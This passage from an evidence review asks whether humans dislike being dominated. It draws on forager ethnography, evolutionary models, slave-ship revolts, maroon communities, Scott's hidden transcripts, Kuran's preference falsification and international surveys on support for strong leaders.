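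The two sides also disagree about whether recent foragers live in unusually poor places. If farmers took all the best land, the equality of the remaining foragers may reflect poverty. Two studies compared plant growth on foragers' and farmers' land and found no difference. Singh and Glowacki object that these studies left out the regions that now support industrial societies, such as the Nile and Ganges valleys, and counted wood as part of a forest's productivity even though people can't eat it. Defenders also argue, as Thomson and colleagues summarise, that the Pleistocene climate was so unstable that groups may have needed strict sharing to survive.

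A few rich coasts could have influenced human evolution out of proportion to their area, because they could have held a large share of the population. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 patches of land of equal size. Of these, 499 are as sparsely populated as the land of the !Kung, with up to 16 people per 100 square kilometres. The last is as densely populated as the land of the most crowded foragers of New Guinea, with 2,500. About one person in four would live in the crowded patch.

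The best-known evidence for rank in the Ice Age comes from burials. At Sungir in Russia, people buried two children with lances of mammoth tusk and thousands of ivory beads. Archaeologists estimate that the beads at the site took 10,000 hours to make. Since children could hardly have earned such honours, many archaeologists infer that they inherited their rank. Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, call hereditary rank "the most improbable interpretation of all". They note that a remarkable number of the people buried this way had physical differences such as dwarfism, great height or deformities from birth. Most people in this period did not receive such a burial, and some of those who did were pinned down with wood or stones. Mourners may have been honouring people they found strange and perhaps dangerous, in which case the graves are weak evidence of who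 gave orders to the living.

Neither an egalitarian past nor a varied one would settle whether people dislike domination. Singh and Glowacki do, however, argue that the urge to dominate, which people show even in egalitarian bands, makes more sense if dominating others sometimes brought advantages. If bands had punished every bully for tens of thousands of years, natural selection should have weakened the urge. A varied past could have preserved a dislike of being dominated for a similar reason, since people would have had rulers to escape from and freer places to go.

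### Hierarchy by season

Wengrow, an archaeologist, and Graeber, an anthropologist, propose that the same people in ancient societies deliberately moved between equality and hierarchy as the seasons changed. They support this with ethnographies from the early twentieth century.

In summer, Inuit families dispersed under a senior man who had the right to coerce his sons. In winter they gathered in large communal houses, where leaders had to persuade. The Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast did the reverse. Their nobles and commoners formed a strict hierarchy in the winter settlements, then split up in summer into smaller clan groups that were still ranked but less coercive. The Kwakiutl also used different names in the two seasons. Wengrow and Graeber infer that people who reorganized their society twice a year must have known it could take more than one form.

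The peoples of the North American Plains are the most useful case for studying domination. In late summer, small bands of Cheyenne and Lakota came together for the buffalo hunt, and a police force took charge. It confiscated the meat of anyone who hunted without permission, whipped the offender, destroyed his property and killed him if he resisted. Its authority ended when the bands dispersed. Different clans or warrior societies also took turns policing, so those who held this power one year had to submit to it the next.

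Those who obeyed the police accepted orders backed by violence, so they can't have objected to coercion as such. They did limit how long anyone could hold the power, and the rotation gave each year's police a reason to be careful. People might behave this way if they mainly disliked unchecked power. The Inuit and Kwakiutl cases are less clear, because people can know that society could be different without having a say in it. A Kwakiutl commoner who returned to a low rank every winter may have approved of the arrangement, or may have had nowhere else to spend the winter.

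Wengrow and Graeber suggest that people in Ice Age Europe alternated in a similar way, because they lived with strong seasonal changes and hunted migrating herds. This is plausible, but gatherings leave clearer traces than the rules people followed at them.

### Deference as a virtue

If people everywhere dislike being dominated, we might expect some societies to treat obedience as a vice. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such cases in writings on 60 societies from a standard sample designed to represent the world's regions. They were testing a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

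The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources. Coders decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable. Altschul (2024), in *Whither dominance?*, notes that 133 of the judgements concerned respect for superiors and that all 133 were favourable.

The only exception in the set was the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and not intimidated by other people's aggressive powers. Curry and colleagues treat this as a conflict between two virtues, but it is also a rare case of a society praising someone for refusing to be intimidated.

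The result is weaker evidence for willing submission than it may appear, because the category of respect included more than loyalty and obedience to those higher in a hierarchy. It also covered polite forms of address, respect for parents and older people, and due respect for peers and rivals. Someone can honour a grandmother or a skilled elder without being dominated. Coders also agreed only moderately on which paragraphs belonged in this category, though they settled their differences by discussion. They scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

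More importantly, the coding does not record whose opinion a paragraph expresses. An ethnographer who wrote that the people honour their chief might have learned this from the chief, his relatives or his servants, and the coders would count the sentence as approval in each case. They also were not looking for praise of resistance to a tyrant, because it was not one of the seven behaviours. The study therefore shows that many societies publicly value deference, and that outright moral condemnation of it is hard to find. A subordinate could share that value and still resent his own master, or could repeat it only because his superiors expected him to.

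### How resentment and submission could evolve together

In the theory that Curry and colleagues tested, deference is useful because it prevents fights. Biologists study such situations with the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth *b*. A hawk always fights for it, whereas a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an equal chance of winning *b* or losing *c*, so each gets (*b* − *c*)/2 on average.

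*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* (Lin and Schank, 2022) uses this game to model primate groups. In one case, where *b* is 6 and *c* is 12, a hawk that meets another hawk loses 3 on average, while a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. Giving way to a hawk is better than fighting it, but still a bad outcome. An animal that did not mind giving way would have no reason to try again when its rival was ill or alone, or when it had found an ally. Natural selection could therefore favour animals that give way but keep disliking it.

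People can also leave. Singh and Glowacki describe a theory in which someone who controls a rich fishing site or waterhole becomes the patron of people who depend on it. The patron can take more and more from them until they would do better to leave or fight. Suppose a household at such a site produces 100 units of food a year beyond what it needs to survive. On poorer land it would produce 60 and lose 10 by moving, which would leave it with 50. If the household cares only about food, it will stay as long as the patron leaves it more than 50, so he can take almost 50.

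Now suppose that the household dislikes having a master, and that this dislike is as bad for it as losing 10 units of food. It stays only if

*share left to it* − 10 > *value of leaving*

The patron must now leave the household more than 60, so he can take only about 40. The table shows how this limit changes with its alternatives.

| The household's alternative | Value of leaving | Most the patron can take if the household cares only about food | Most he can take if it also dislikes having a master |
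|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good site nearby | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Poorer land | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Poorer land, leaving its winter stores behind | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Hardly any land, because others hold every good site | 10 | 90 | 80 |

Stored food makes leaving harder, because a family that goes in autumn abandons the dried fish it was counting on for the winter. It also gives the patron more reason to take a large share, because fish that would soon rot can feed his followers for months once dried. A little storage doesn't tie families to a patron, because they would lose little by leaving. The !Kung, for example, dried meat for weeks or months without becoming anyone's dependants.

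When every good site has an owner, the patron can take most of what the household produces. Slavery goes further by using force to stop people from leaving. If flight is likely to end in recapture or death, staying with barely enough to survive is still better than fleeing, so the master can take everything else.

The household dislikes having a master to the same degree in every row of the last column, but the amount it will give up ranges from nothing to 80 units. The amount of domination people tolerate is therefore a poor measure of how much they dislike it.

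The example also suggests how such a dislike could evolve. A household on poorer land that is known to dislike having a master keeps 60 units instead of 50. But a household whose dislike was worth 60 units would accept no terms and leave for a life worth 50. A moderate dislike does best, but only if the patron knows about it, perhaps because other households have already left.

Subordinates may also get something in return. Singh and Glowacki mention two other explanations of why rich places produce leaders: crowded communities need someone to settle disputes and coordinate work, and people who own a valuable site need someone to organise its defence. A family might therefore stay with a chief in exchange for protection, because of a threat, or for both reasons.

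### From resentment to equality in a model

Subordinates who cannot leave may still be able to act together. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, built a computer model in which shared resentment overturns a hierarchy once people can gossip well enough. It represents 15 males in a foraging band of about 30. Nobody in the model is altruistic. Each male has a single number that combines his drive to dominate with his resentment at being dominated. His power is this number adjusted for age, rising from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and falling back to zero at 50.

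A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can share grievances and plan together. For a coalition of *N* males, the factor is

γ(*N*) = γ_max / [1 + (*N*/150)²]

Here γ_max is the group's level of language skill. The denominator grows with the size of the coalition because keeping up with many people takes time, and 150 is a common estimate of how many one person can manage. For 15 males the denominator is 1.01, so size hardly matters. A male joins a coalition only if his joining increases its power and gives him a higher rank than he has alone.

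All 15 together outrank the strongest male when

γ_max > 1.01 × (*power of the strongest male*) / (*total power of all 15*)

For example, if the strongest has a power of 0.30 and the total is 1.80, the tipping point is about 0.17. He rules below that point, however much the others resent him, but above it he does best to join the coalition, since otherwise he would fall to the bottom.

In a typical run, a single male was always in charge until γ_max reached about 0.15. Between about 0.15 and 0.35, the group switched between rule by one male and rule by a coalition of all 15, because an unusually powerful male could still take over in his prime. Above 0.35, the coalition was permanent. The change was sudden, and no smaller coalition ever ruled. Calmettes and Weiss also allowed for free-riders, who join a coalition but shirk when there is a fight. This raised the tipping point only slightly,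 to 0.18. In a group of 1,500, gossip could no longer keep everyone in one coalition, and about ten coalitions of roughly 150 shared power.

The model shows how one set of feelings could produce either a hierarchy or an equal band, but it is poor evidence that the feelings exist, because Calmettes and Weiss assumed them. They also combined ambition and resentment into one number, so the model cannot isolate the effect of resentment. Males in the model join coalitions only to improve their rank, so purely ambitious males would behave the same way.

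Lin and Schank's model produces fairly equal groups without any resentment. Standard theory predicts that half of the animals will be hawks when the whole population mixes freely and the harm from fighting is twice the value of the resource. In groups that split on reaching 12 to 20 members, only 10 to 12 per cent were hawks. Doves never resist anyone, so these groups were peaceful because they contained few hawks, not because other members restrained them. An observer of a real band like this could easily conclude that its members were averse to being dominated, even if none of them were.

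In this model, the share of hawks rose when more of the young moved to other groups at birth, because hawks could spread to groups of doves and exploit them. Movement between groups can therefore help bullies find new victims, even though being able to leave protects people from a patron who needs them to stay.

### Influence without force

Inequality can arise without bullying. Morgan and colleagues' study of prestige suggests that people can create very unequal influence by freely choosing whom to follow.

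The study began with a computer model of 400 individuals, each of whom repeatedly chose someone to copy. Individuals gained prestige when others copied them, which made others more likely to copy them again. A number called prestige sensitivity set the strength of this effect. At 0, prestige made no difference. At 1, an individual's influence grew in proportion to prestige, and above 1 it grew faster. When distance between individuals did not matter, a sensitivity of 1.5 was enough for the whole population to end up following one individual.

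The researchers then measured the number in people. They recruited 800 participants online and put them in groups of ten. In each round, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. After ten rounds alone, they played forty more in which they made their own judgement and then chose a group member to copy. They could see how often the group had copied each member and how accurate each had recently been. Participants earned money for correct answers.

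Prestige sensitivity was 2.76, which means that a person copied twice as often as a rival has almost seven times as much influence from prestige. Influence within the groups was very uneven, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has all the influence. Participants relied on prestige mainly when they had little information about accuracy. In a simulation of 5,000 generations, prestige sensitivity evolved to about 3, which suggests that the level in the experiment could be an adaptation.

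Morgan and colleagues conclude that hierarchy may be very old in humans and that much of it may have benefited followers. If so, a forager band with one very influential member is not evidence against a dislike of domination, because the others may be free to stop following that person. But the experiment does not show how willing people are to follow leaders. Participants had to copy someone in each of the forty rounds, so they could not refuse to follow, and the people they copied gained no power to punish them. The researchers acknowledge that they left out dominance and that leaders may try to exploit their followers.

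### Other apes

If the aversion is part of human nature, our closest relatives may show signs of it too. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argues that humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all dislike being dominated and form small coalitions against it. He reasons that their common ancestor probably did the same, because the four species are unlikely to have evolved the trait separately. He adds that this ancestor was also ready to dominate others and "equally good at submitting", which extends his ambivalence model to apes.

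Observers can see chimpanzees form coalitions but have to infer whether an aversion to being dominated motivates them. Altschul reports that low-ranking males sometimes join forces to overthrow the top male, but others ally with him to share the benefits of his position. Those who overthrow him may simply want his place. Females often do neither. They enter their own hierarchy near the bottom and move up as older females die, so they may gain more by waiting than by revolting.

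Boehm mentions captive female gorillas who united to drive away a new adult male, but they already had a younger male leading them, so they were choosing between leaders. Female bonobos are a better case. They form coalitions, even with unrelated females, usually to attack a male who has been aggressive to one of them. This is good evidence that they object to aggression, though not that they object to unused power.

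Apes seem to have less of the willing deference that Morgan and colleagues found in people. Chimpanzees prefer to copy individuals who are older, higher in rank and successful, and they pay more attention to, and groom more, those who are good at a new task. But Altschul writes that researchers have not yet identified freely given prestige in apes. High-ranking chimpanzees lead, but often for their own benefit. A top male may take his group to a concentrated patch of food that he can keep for himself, even if the others would eat better elsewhere. Humans may therefore have inherited tendencies to bully, submit and form coalitions, and added prestige as a new reason to follow someone.

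### A fixed or a conditional aversion

The evidence suggests that people resist domination when they have somewhere to go or allies to act with, and mostly submit otherwise. It rules out an aversion so strong that people resist domination wherever they meet it. The seasonal societies are especially good evidence for this, because the same hunters took orders from the police in late summer and from nobody for much of the rest of the year. A difference in character between obedient and independent peoples cannot explain that change.

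It is less clear whether the dislike itself is constant. It might persist in people who submit, or fade when they have no way out. Their behaviour under a secure master would hardly reveal which had happened. In the last row of the table, the patron can take 80 units from a household that still hates having a master and 90 from one that has stopped minding. The two households would behave differently if they had somewhere else to go. Suppose the patron lets each household keep 20 units, and moving would bring it 15. A household that had stopped minding would stay for the extra food, while one that still minded would accept the loss and go.

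## Slavery, subjection and revolt in the historical record

A forager who dislikes a headman can usually leave, but most people in recorded history could not, because a master, a lord or a state would have come after them. These people left far fewer writings than their rulers did, so historians have to judge their feelings mainly from their conduct, and most subjects obeyed most of the time.

### La Boétie's puzzle

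The French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (c. 1548) why so many people obey one man. He argued that a tyrant depends on his subjects for his spies, soldiers and taxes, and would fall without a fight if they stopped helping him. He thought fear might explain why two men obey one, but not why a million do. He suspected that the million lacked the desire to resist rather than the courage.

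His main explanation was custom. People first submit to force, but their children have never known freedom and obey without regret, like a horse that bites the bit at first and later likes it. If so, the aversion fades. He also thought that some people love freedom under every tyrant but never find one another because they cannot speak or act openly, so their aversion survives unseen. Finally, he argued that many people benefit from tyranny. Five or six men advise the tyrant, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under those, until almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. Such people may dislike having a master but care more about what he gives them, including the chance to bully others.

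A million people could obey a tyrant even if every one of them hated him, because someone who stops obeying alone is likely to hang. La Boétie told his readers, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," which may be true of a whole people who resolve it together.

### Revolt on slave ships

Slave ships are a useful place to test these explanations because many captives had lost their freedom only recently and had had little time to get used to subjection, and because the traders kept records.

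Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001), in *The Costs of Coercion*, report that about 8.6 per cent of the slave ships returning to the French port of Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack. They estimate that captives rebelled on 8 to 10 per cent of all slaving voyages. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* puts the figure at about 2 per cent. Gaps in the records probably account for most of the difference. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*, Richardson found 392 recorded revolts in data on more than 27,000 voyages, about 1.5 per cent, but thought that as many as 10 per cent of eighteenth-century ships may have had one.

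Even on the higher estimate, nine in ten voyages had no revolt. The captives on those ships had good reason not to revolt. Crews shackled the men and tortured and killed conspirators. Captives who seized a ship rarely got home, and African slavers captured some of the few ships that returned and resold the people on board.

The pattern of revolts is more informative than the rate. Almost two-thirds of them took place in African waters, where captives still had some hope of reaching land. Revolts were also more common on less crowded ships and on ships that carried women and children. Behrendt and colleagues explain that crews thought women were docile, so they restrained them less and often kept them near the weapons. National Geographic's *Into the Depths* describes women who took tools to break the men's chains, and revolts led by women on the Dutch ship Unity. These cases help fill a gap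 in Boehm's evidence, which mostly concerns men, by showing that some women rebelled when they had the means.

Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, offer another explanation of why crowded ships had fewer revolts. Every captive would gain from a successful revolt, but each would do best if others took the risk. One more rebel might raise the chance of success by two percentage points on a ship with fifty men, but by only a fraction of a point on a ship with three hundred. The punishment for failure is the same on both ships, so a captive on the larger one has less reason to join. Marcum and Skarbek also argue that a common language and culture made revolt easier, and that captains mixed captives from different regions to prevent it.

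Regional differences show that revolt is a poor measure of how much captives disliked slavery. People from Upper Guinea, in the far west of Africa, made up about 10 per cent of captives but accounted for 40 per cent of revolts. People from the Congo basin and Angola made up nearly half of captives but accounted for 10 per cent of revolts. Relative to their numbers, the first group revolted about twenty times as often. This gap is more likely to reflect differences in their chances of organising than a twentyfold difference in how much they minded slavery, although researchers disagree about how much conditions in each region of Africa contributed.

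Even failed resistance affected the trade. Some traders doubled their crews, which raised the cost of a voyage, and many avoided Upper Guinea when they could buy people elsewhere. Richardson estimates that these costs kept about 600,000 Africans from being shipped to America in the long eighteenth century. Being known to be ready to resist can therefore benefit even people who never do, much as a patron takes less from a household that might leave.

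### Flight and maroon communities

Running away takes less coordination than revolt, and it was far more common. In *Runaway Slaves* (1999), the historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimated that by the mid-nineteenth century more than 50,000 people a year ran away from slaveholders in the United States, a little over 1 per cent of the enslaved population. Most stayed away for only days or weeks, often to see a husband or wife or to avoid a whipping.

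Leaving for good was much more dangerous, especially for families. Dickinson College has documented an attempt in Missouri in November 1849, when about thirty-five people armed themselves to fight their way out of their county. Their pursuers captured them, and slaveholders then broke up several of the families.

Escape could be permanent where forests or mountains gave people somewhere to live. Runaways, known as maroons, formed communities in many parts of the Americas. The largest, Palmares in Brazil, held thousands of people for much of the seventeenth century. On the West African island of São Tomé, maroons attacked isolated farms from fortified settlements in the forest. According to Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade*, the Portuguese gave up a plan to bring in more settlers because of these attacks. In 1595, more than half of the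 island's enslaved population joined a revolt led by a man named Amador.

Planters understood that their ability to hold people captive depended on where they held them. Behrendt and colleagues note that Europeans tried to run plantations on Africa's Gold Coast but could not keep control, partly because enslaved people escaped. Africans enslaved in the Americas could not easily return home because they would have had to cross an ocean.

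Even so, people who fled or rebelled did not all object to the same thing. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, Eugene Genovese (1979) writes that many revolts began as desperate reactions to hunger, extreme severity or the sudden loss of a privilege. In others, such as the maroon wars, people aimed to leave slave society and rebuild an older way of life. A community that risked war to live without any master is much better evidence of an aversion to being dominated than a revolt over rations, which shows only that people objected to being starved.

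### Foot-dragging and hidden transcripts

James Scott, a political scientist at Yale, thought that anyone who counted only revolts and escapes would miss most resistance. From 1978 to 1980 he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, which he called Sedaka and described in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Richer farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, so poor families lost the wages they had earned by cutting and threshing rice.

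Scott argued that people who cannot risk open defiance usually resist by foot-dragging, pilfering and evasion. The poor people he studied did not riot. Some women in planting gangs tried to avoid working for farmers who had hired machines, saying they were busy rather than announcing a boycott, but they gave way when farmers threatened to bring in outsiders. Sacks of rice disappeared at night. People were polite to a rich landowner's face but called him Haji Broom behind his back, because he had swept up so much land.

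In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott extended the argument to slavery, serfdom and caste. He distinguished the public transcript, which is how subordinates speak and act in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say among themselves. One of his examples comes from Mary Livermore, a governess from New England who worked on a Virginia plantation before the Civil War. An enslaved woman there named Aggy was normally quiet and deferential, and the master had presumably never seen her otherwise. But after he beat her daughter in front of her and left, Aggy told Livermore that she longed for a day when God would take vengeance on white people.

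Critics object that this makes the claim hard to refute, because Scott can count obedience as well as defiance in its favour. A slow worker may be tired rather than defiant, and someone who steals rice may be hungry. The political theorist Steven Lukes added that evidence of hidden defiance does not rule out real acceptance, because some subordinates may consent while others only pretend to.

Scott's theory does predict, however, that deference will decline when the powerful are out of hearing and that complaints will come into the open when the danger passes. He also described conditions in which subordinates might sincerely accept their position. They might do so if they are isolated under constant surveillance, with no private place to compare grievances, or if they have a good chance of taking power later, as when a young wife who obeys her mother-in-law expects to rule over her own daughters-in-law.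 Sincere acceptance everywhere, even among subordinates who could talk freely and had no hope of gaining power, would have refuted the theory.

This reply is fairly good, but it leaves problems with the evidence. People also adjust what they say to please their equals. A servant who was fond of his master might hide it from the other servants, so private talk is not always more honest than public talk. Scott also chose harsh systems where he expected to find resentment, and he could not show how many people shared it.

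The grievances Scott recorded are not always about domination. The poor of Sedaka complained that rich neighbours no longer gave them work, charity and respect. They appealed to an older arrangement in which a good patron had obligations, so many of them may have wanted a better patron rather than none. Aggy was angry about her daughter's beating, which any mother would hate. Scott's cases are strong evidence that deference is a poor guide to feelings, but weaker evidence that people dislike unchecked power as such.

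### Kuran's thresholds

People who hide their resentment from their rulers may also hide it from one another. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. He distinguishes the private preference a person would express in a secret ballot from the preference that person states in public. *Preference falsification* means stating a false preference in public because of social or political pressure.

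In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must be protesting before he or she will join in. In his standard example, ten people have these thresholds, in per cent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings the total to 10 per cent. The next two need 20 per cent, so nobody follows. If an insult from a policeman lowers one of their thresholds to 10, that person joins and brings the total to 20 per cent, which is enough for the other. With 30 per cent protesting, the next person joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 stays at home.

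A small change in one person's threshold can greatly change the size of a protest. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, only two people would have protested after the same insult. In either case, the number of protesters would be a bad measure of how many people disliked the government.

A threshold does not measure dislike either. In Kuran's model, someone sides with the opposition when

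F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people the person expects to support the opposition. F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the social reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. The person's private preference is x, which runs from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete opposition. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when the public position matches the private one.

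To see what follows, suppose that F(S) = S, f(1 − S) = 3(1 − S) and N(x) = nx, where n is how much honesty matters to the person. The threshold is then

[3 + n(1 − 2x)] / 4

| Private view of the government | Threshold if honesty matters little (n = 1) | Threshold if honesty matters a lot (n = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely against (x = 1) | 50% | 0% |
| Mostly against (x = 0.75) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
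| Undecided (x = 0.5) | 75% | 75% |
| Mostly in favour (x = 0.25) | 87.5% | Never joins |

Someone who mostly opposes the government but hates pretending to support it will protest before someone who opposes it completely but doesn't mind pretending. A mild supporter may also join once nearly everyone else has. So some people who stay silent may be opponents, and a large protest may include supporters.

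Kuran's account of Iran is consistent with this. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, the CIA concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini predicted victory in public but told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In December 1978 his aides were still trying to find him somewhere to live once France stopped letting him stay. Many of the Shah's supporters changed sides as his defeat became more likely, while others held out at great risk even after he had gone.

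A sudden revolution does not prove that people had long hidden their hatred, though. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) presents a model, based on the Tunisian revolution, in which an uprising starts abruptly when attitudes spread between people who know one another, without anyone weighing costs and benefits. People may also change their minds. In some models reviewed in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a person who at first sees no good reason to rebel joins after watching enough others do so.

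Real movements can succeed with far fewer people than Kuran's nine in ten. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Chenoweth's later work led to the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has withstood a protest that drew 3.5 per cent of its population at the protest's peak. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes it as a tendency, because Bahrain's movement failed even though more than 6 per cent took part. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent, so more than 96 in every 100 people were absent from even their largest protests.

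Chenoweth, quoted by Commons Library, thinks that protesters are usually "the tip of the iceberg", but adds that only thorough opinion polling could measure how many other people support them. The majority who did not take part included children, people who were ill or frightened, people who did not care and people who supported the government. The number of participants is therefore a rough minimum for the number of discontented people, but it puts almost no upper limit on that number.

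### Rebels who wanted a king or a throne

Many rebels wanted a better ruler. English rebels in 1381 declared their loyalty to the young King Richard II while they killed his ministers. In 1773 Yemelyan Pugachev raised a huge revolt in Russia by claiming to be Tsar Peter III, who was dead. La Boétie had also noticed that people blame a tyrant's favourites for their troubles rather than the tyrant.

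Scott, drawing on the historian Daniel Field, suggested that such loyalty could protect peasants, because those who defied officials in the tsar's name could later plead that they had misunderstood his wishes. That may explain some petitions and local disturbances. But Pugachev's followers fought the tsarist army and could expect no mercy if they lost, so the excuse would hardly have helped them. Some of them probably did want a good tsar, and objected to being oppressed but perhaps not to being ruled by someone with unchecked power.

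People have even asked for a king. La Boétie was furious with the biblical Israelites, who in his view had appointed a tyrant needlessly. In the story, the prophet Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons, their fields and a tenth of their produce, but they still want one to lead them in battle. Even if the story isn't historical, its writers evidently found the choice believable. People who choose this way may fear an enemy more than they dislike being dominated, or they may not much mind being dominated.

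Other rebels became masters. Amador called himself king of São Tomé. The people of Palmares kept some of the captives they took in raids as slaves. Jamaica's maroons won recognition of their freedom in 1739 by signing treaties that required them to return future runaways. The Mamluks, soldiers bought as slaves, seized power in Egypt in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years while continuing to buy slaves for their army. La Boétie wrote that plotters against the Roman emperors schemed "to drive away the tyrant, but to retain tyranny".

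This fits Boehm's view that the same person may hate being dominated and enjoy dominating others, so it doesn't show that these people had been content to have masters. But it does make a revolt poor evidence that the rebels believed nobody should be dominated. Eltis writes in *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run* that all societies once accepted slavery as useful and unremarkable. The people who left records of this acceptance were mostly free, but the Mamluks and the people of Palmares show that some who had been slaves shared it.

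Subjects who fight for their rulers are a harder problem for the claim. Many had no choice, since armies conscripted them and shot deserters. Others were resisting a different master, like the peasants of the Vendée, in western France, who rose for Church and king in 1793 just after the new republic had tried to conscript them. But some people apparently liked a ruler who had unchecked power over them, at least if his cruelty mostly fell on others. La Boétie, citing the Roman historian Tacitus, says that the common people of Rome mourned Nero because they remembered his games and festivals. Nero could no longer punish anyone, so the mourners were probably sincere.

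Free people also often fail to keep their freedom. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy began to weaken. Nearly 70 per cent ended in full authoritarian rule. Some citizens were probably afraid, while others may have wanted the leader who was taking power.

### When the danger falls

Open revolt depends on its chance of success, so a better test of aversion is whether the same people leave when leaving suddenly becomes safer. The American Civil War comes close to such a test. Before the war, few enslaved people in the South escaped for good. As Union armies advanced, about half a million of them reached Union lines, roughly one in eight of the enslaved population. Many had lived quietly for decades, and slaveholders who had thought them loyal were often astonished when they left.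 Most had been born into slavery, but custom had evidently not made them content, contrary to what La Boétie's main explanation would have predicted.

People who left slavery may have wanted to escape whippings, find lost relatives or earn wages. What they did after emancipation helps to separate these motives from an aversion to being dominated. Many freed people refused to go back to work in gangs under an overseer, even for pay, and tried to rent land or farm it for a share of the crop. In *Been in the Storm So Long* (1979), the historian Leon Litwack describes a cook in South Carolina who left her former mistress despite being offered more than she would earn elsewhere. She said that if she stayed she would never know she was free.

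Her choice resembles that of the household that gives up food to escape a patron, and hunger, cruelty or greed do not easily explain it. She may have wanted to run her own life, or to be rid of a woman who had once owned her, and the two motives are hard to separate here. Many others stayed, often because they had no land, money or safe place to go. Emancipation is therefore good evidence that a great many enslaved people had wanted to be free of their masters while appearing to accept them. It is much weaker evidence about milder kinds of subjection, such as that of a tenant under a fair landlord, where people had less to gain by leaving and historians have fewer cases of a sudden chance to leave.

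## Surveys on strong leaders, authority and obedience

Pollsters have asked people in most of the world's countries how they would like to be governed, whereas historians have to infer what enslaved people and subjects felt from what they did. The big international surveys have no question about whether people mind being dominated. The closest one is whether it would be good to have a leader whom parliament, the courts or the voters could not stop. Such a leader would have unchecked power over the respondents too, so if many of them approve, that counts against the claim that the aversion is universal.

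### How many people favour an unchecked leader

The World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, has the longest record. Its interviewers ask people to rate "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". QoG, a data archive at the University of Gothenburg, lists that wording for 85 countries. IHSN, an international catalogue of household surveys, gives the raw counts for the wave of 2005 to 2009, in which 28,604 people called such a leader very or fairly good and 45,918 called him fairly or very bad. Among those with an opinion, 38 per cent were in favour, though raw counts are only a rough guide to whole populations.

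Support seems to have grown since then. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*, which summarises an analysis by The Economist, puts support at more than two-fifths in a later wave. Another Democracy Digest article gives 52 per cent, but it takes the number from a magazine writer. Each wave covers a different set of countries, which may account for some of the rise.

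Only about a tenth of respondents in the Economist's analysis called democracy a bad system, so at least three in ten must have favoured a leader who ignores parliament and elections but did not call democracy bad. Some may not have noticed a conflict, and others may have wanted a democracy in which the winner governs without obstruction.

Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) makes a narrower comparison, across 24 countries. In the spring of 2023, Pew interviewed 3,576 adults in the United States and 27,285 elsewhere. It asked whether rule by a strong leader who could decide things "without interference from parliament or the courts" would be a good way to govern their country. According to Pew's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems*, 26 per cent of people in the median country thought it would, and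 majorities rejected it in all but five countries. Support had risen since 2017 in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures and fallen in four.

Support for a strong leader varies widely between countries. The Wire's *India Leads in Support for Autocracy, Military Rule Among Surveyed Nations* reports 67 per cent support in India (up from 55 per cent in 2017), followed by 52 per cent in Kenya and 51 per cent in Indonesia. In Sweden, only 8 per cent favoured either a strong leader or military rule, compared with 85 per cent in India.

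In 2024 and 2025, the survey network Afrobarometer interviewed 50,961 people face to face in 38 African countries and asked whether they would approve of abolishing elections and parliament so that the president could decide everything. On average, 79 per cent disapproved and 16 per cent approved (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026, *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*). Disapproval ranged from 48 per cent in Tunisia, the only country where less than half disapproved, to 95 per cent in Seychelles. In Eswatini, which has an absolute monarch and effectively bans political parties, 88 per cent disapproved.

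Kenya's results in the two surveys seem to conflict. About half of Kenyans told Pew that a strong leader free of parliament and the courts would be good, but 91 per cent told Afrobarometer that they disapproved of a president who decided everything. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but hardly by that much, and the difference in wording is a better explanation. Pew's description leaves elections in place, so a Kenyan could picture a president who overrules judges for five years and then has to face the voters. Many Kenyans seem willing to accept weaker limits on a ruler as long as they can still remove him.

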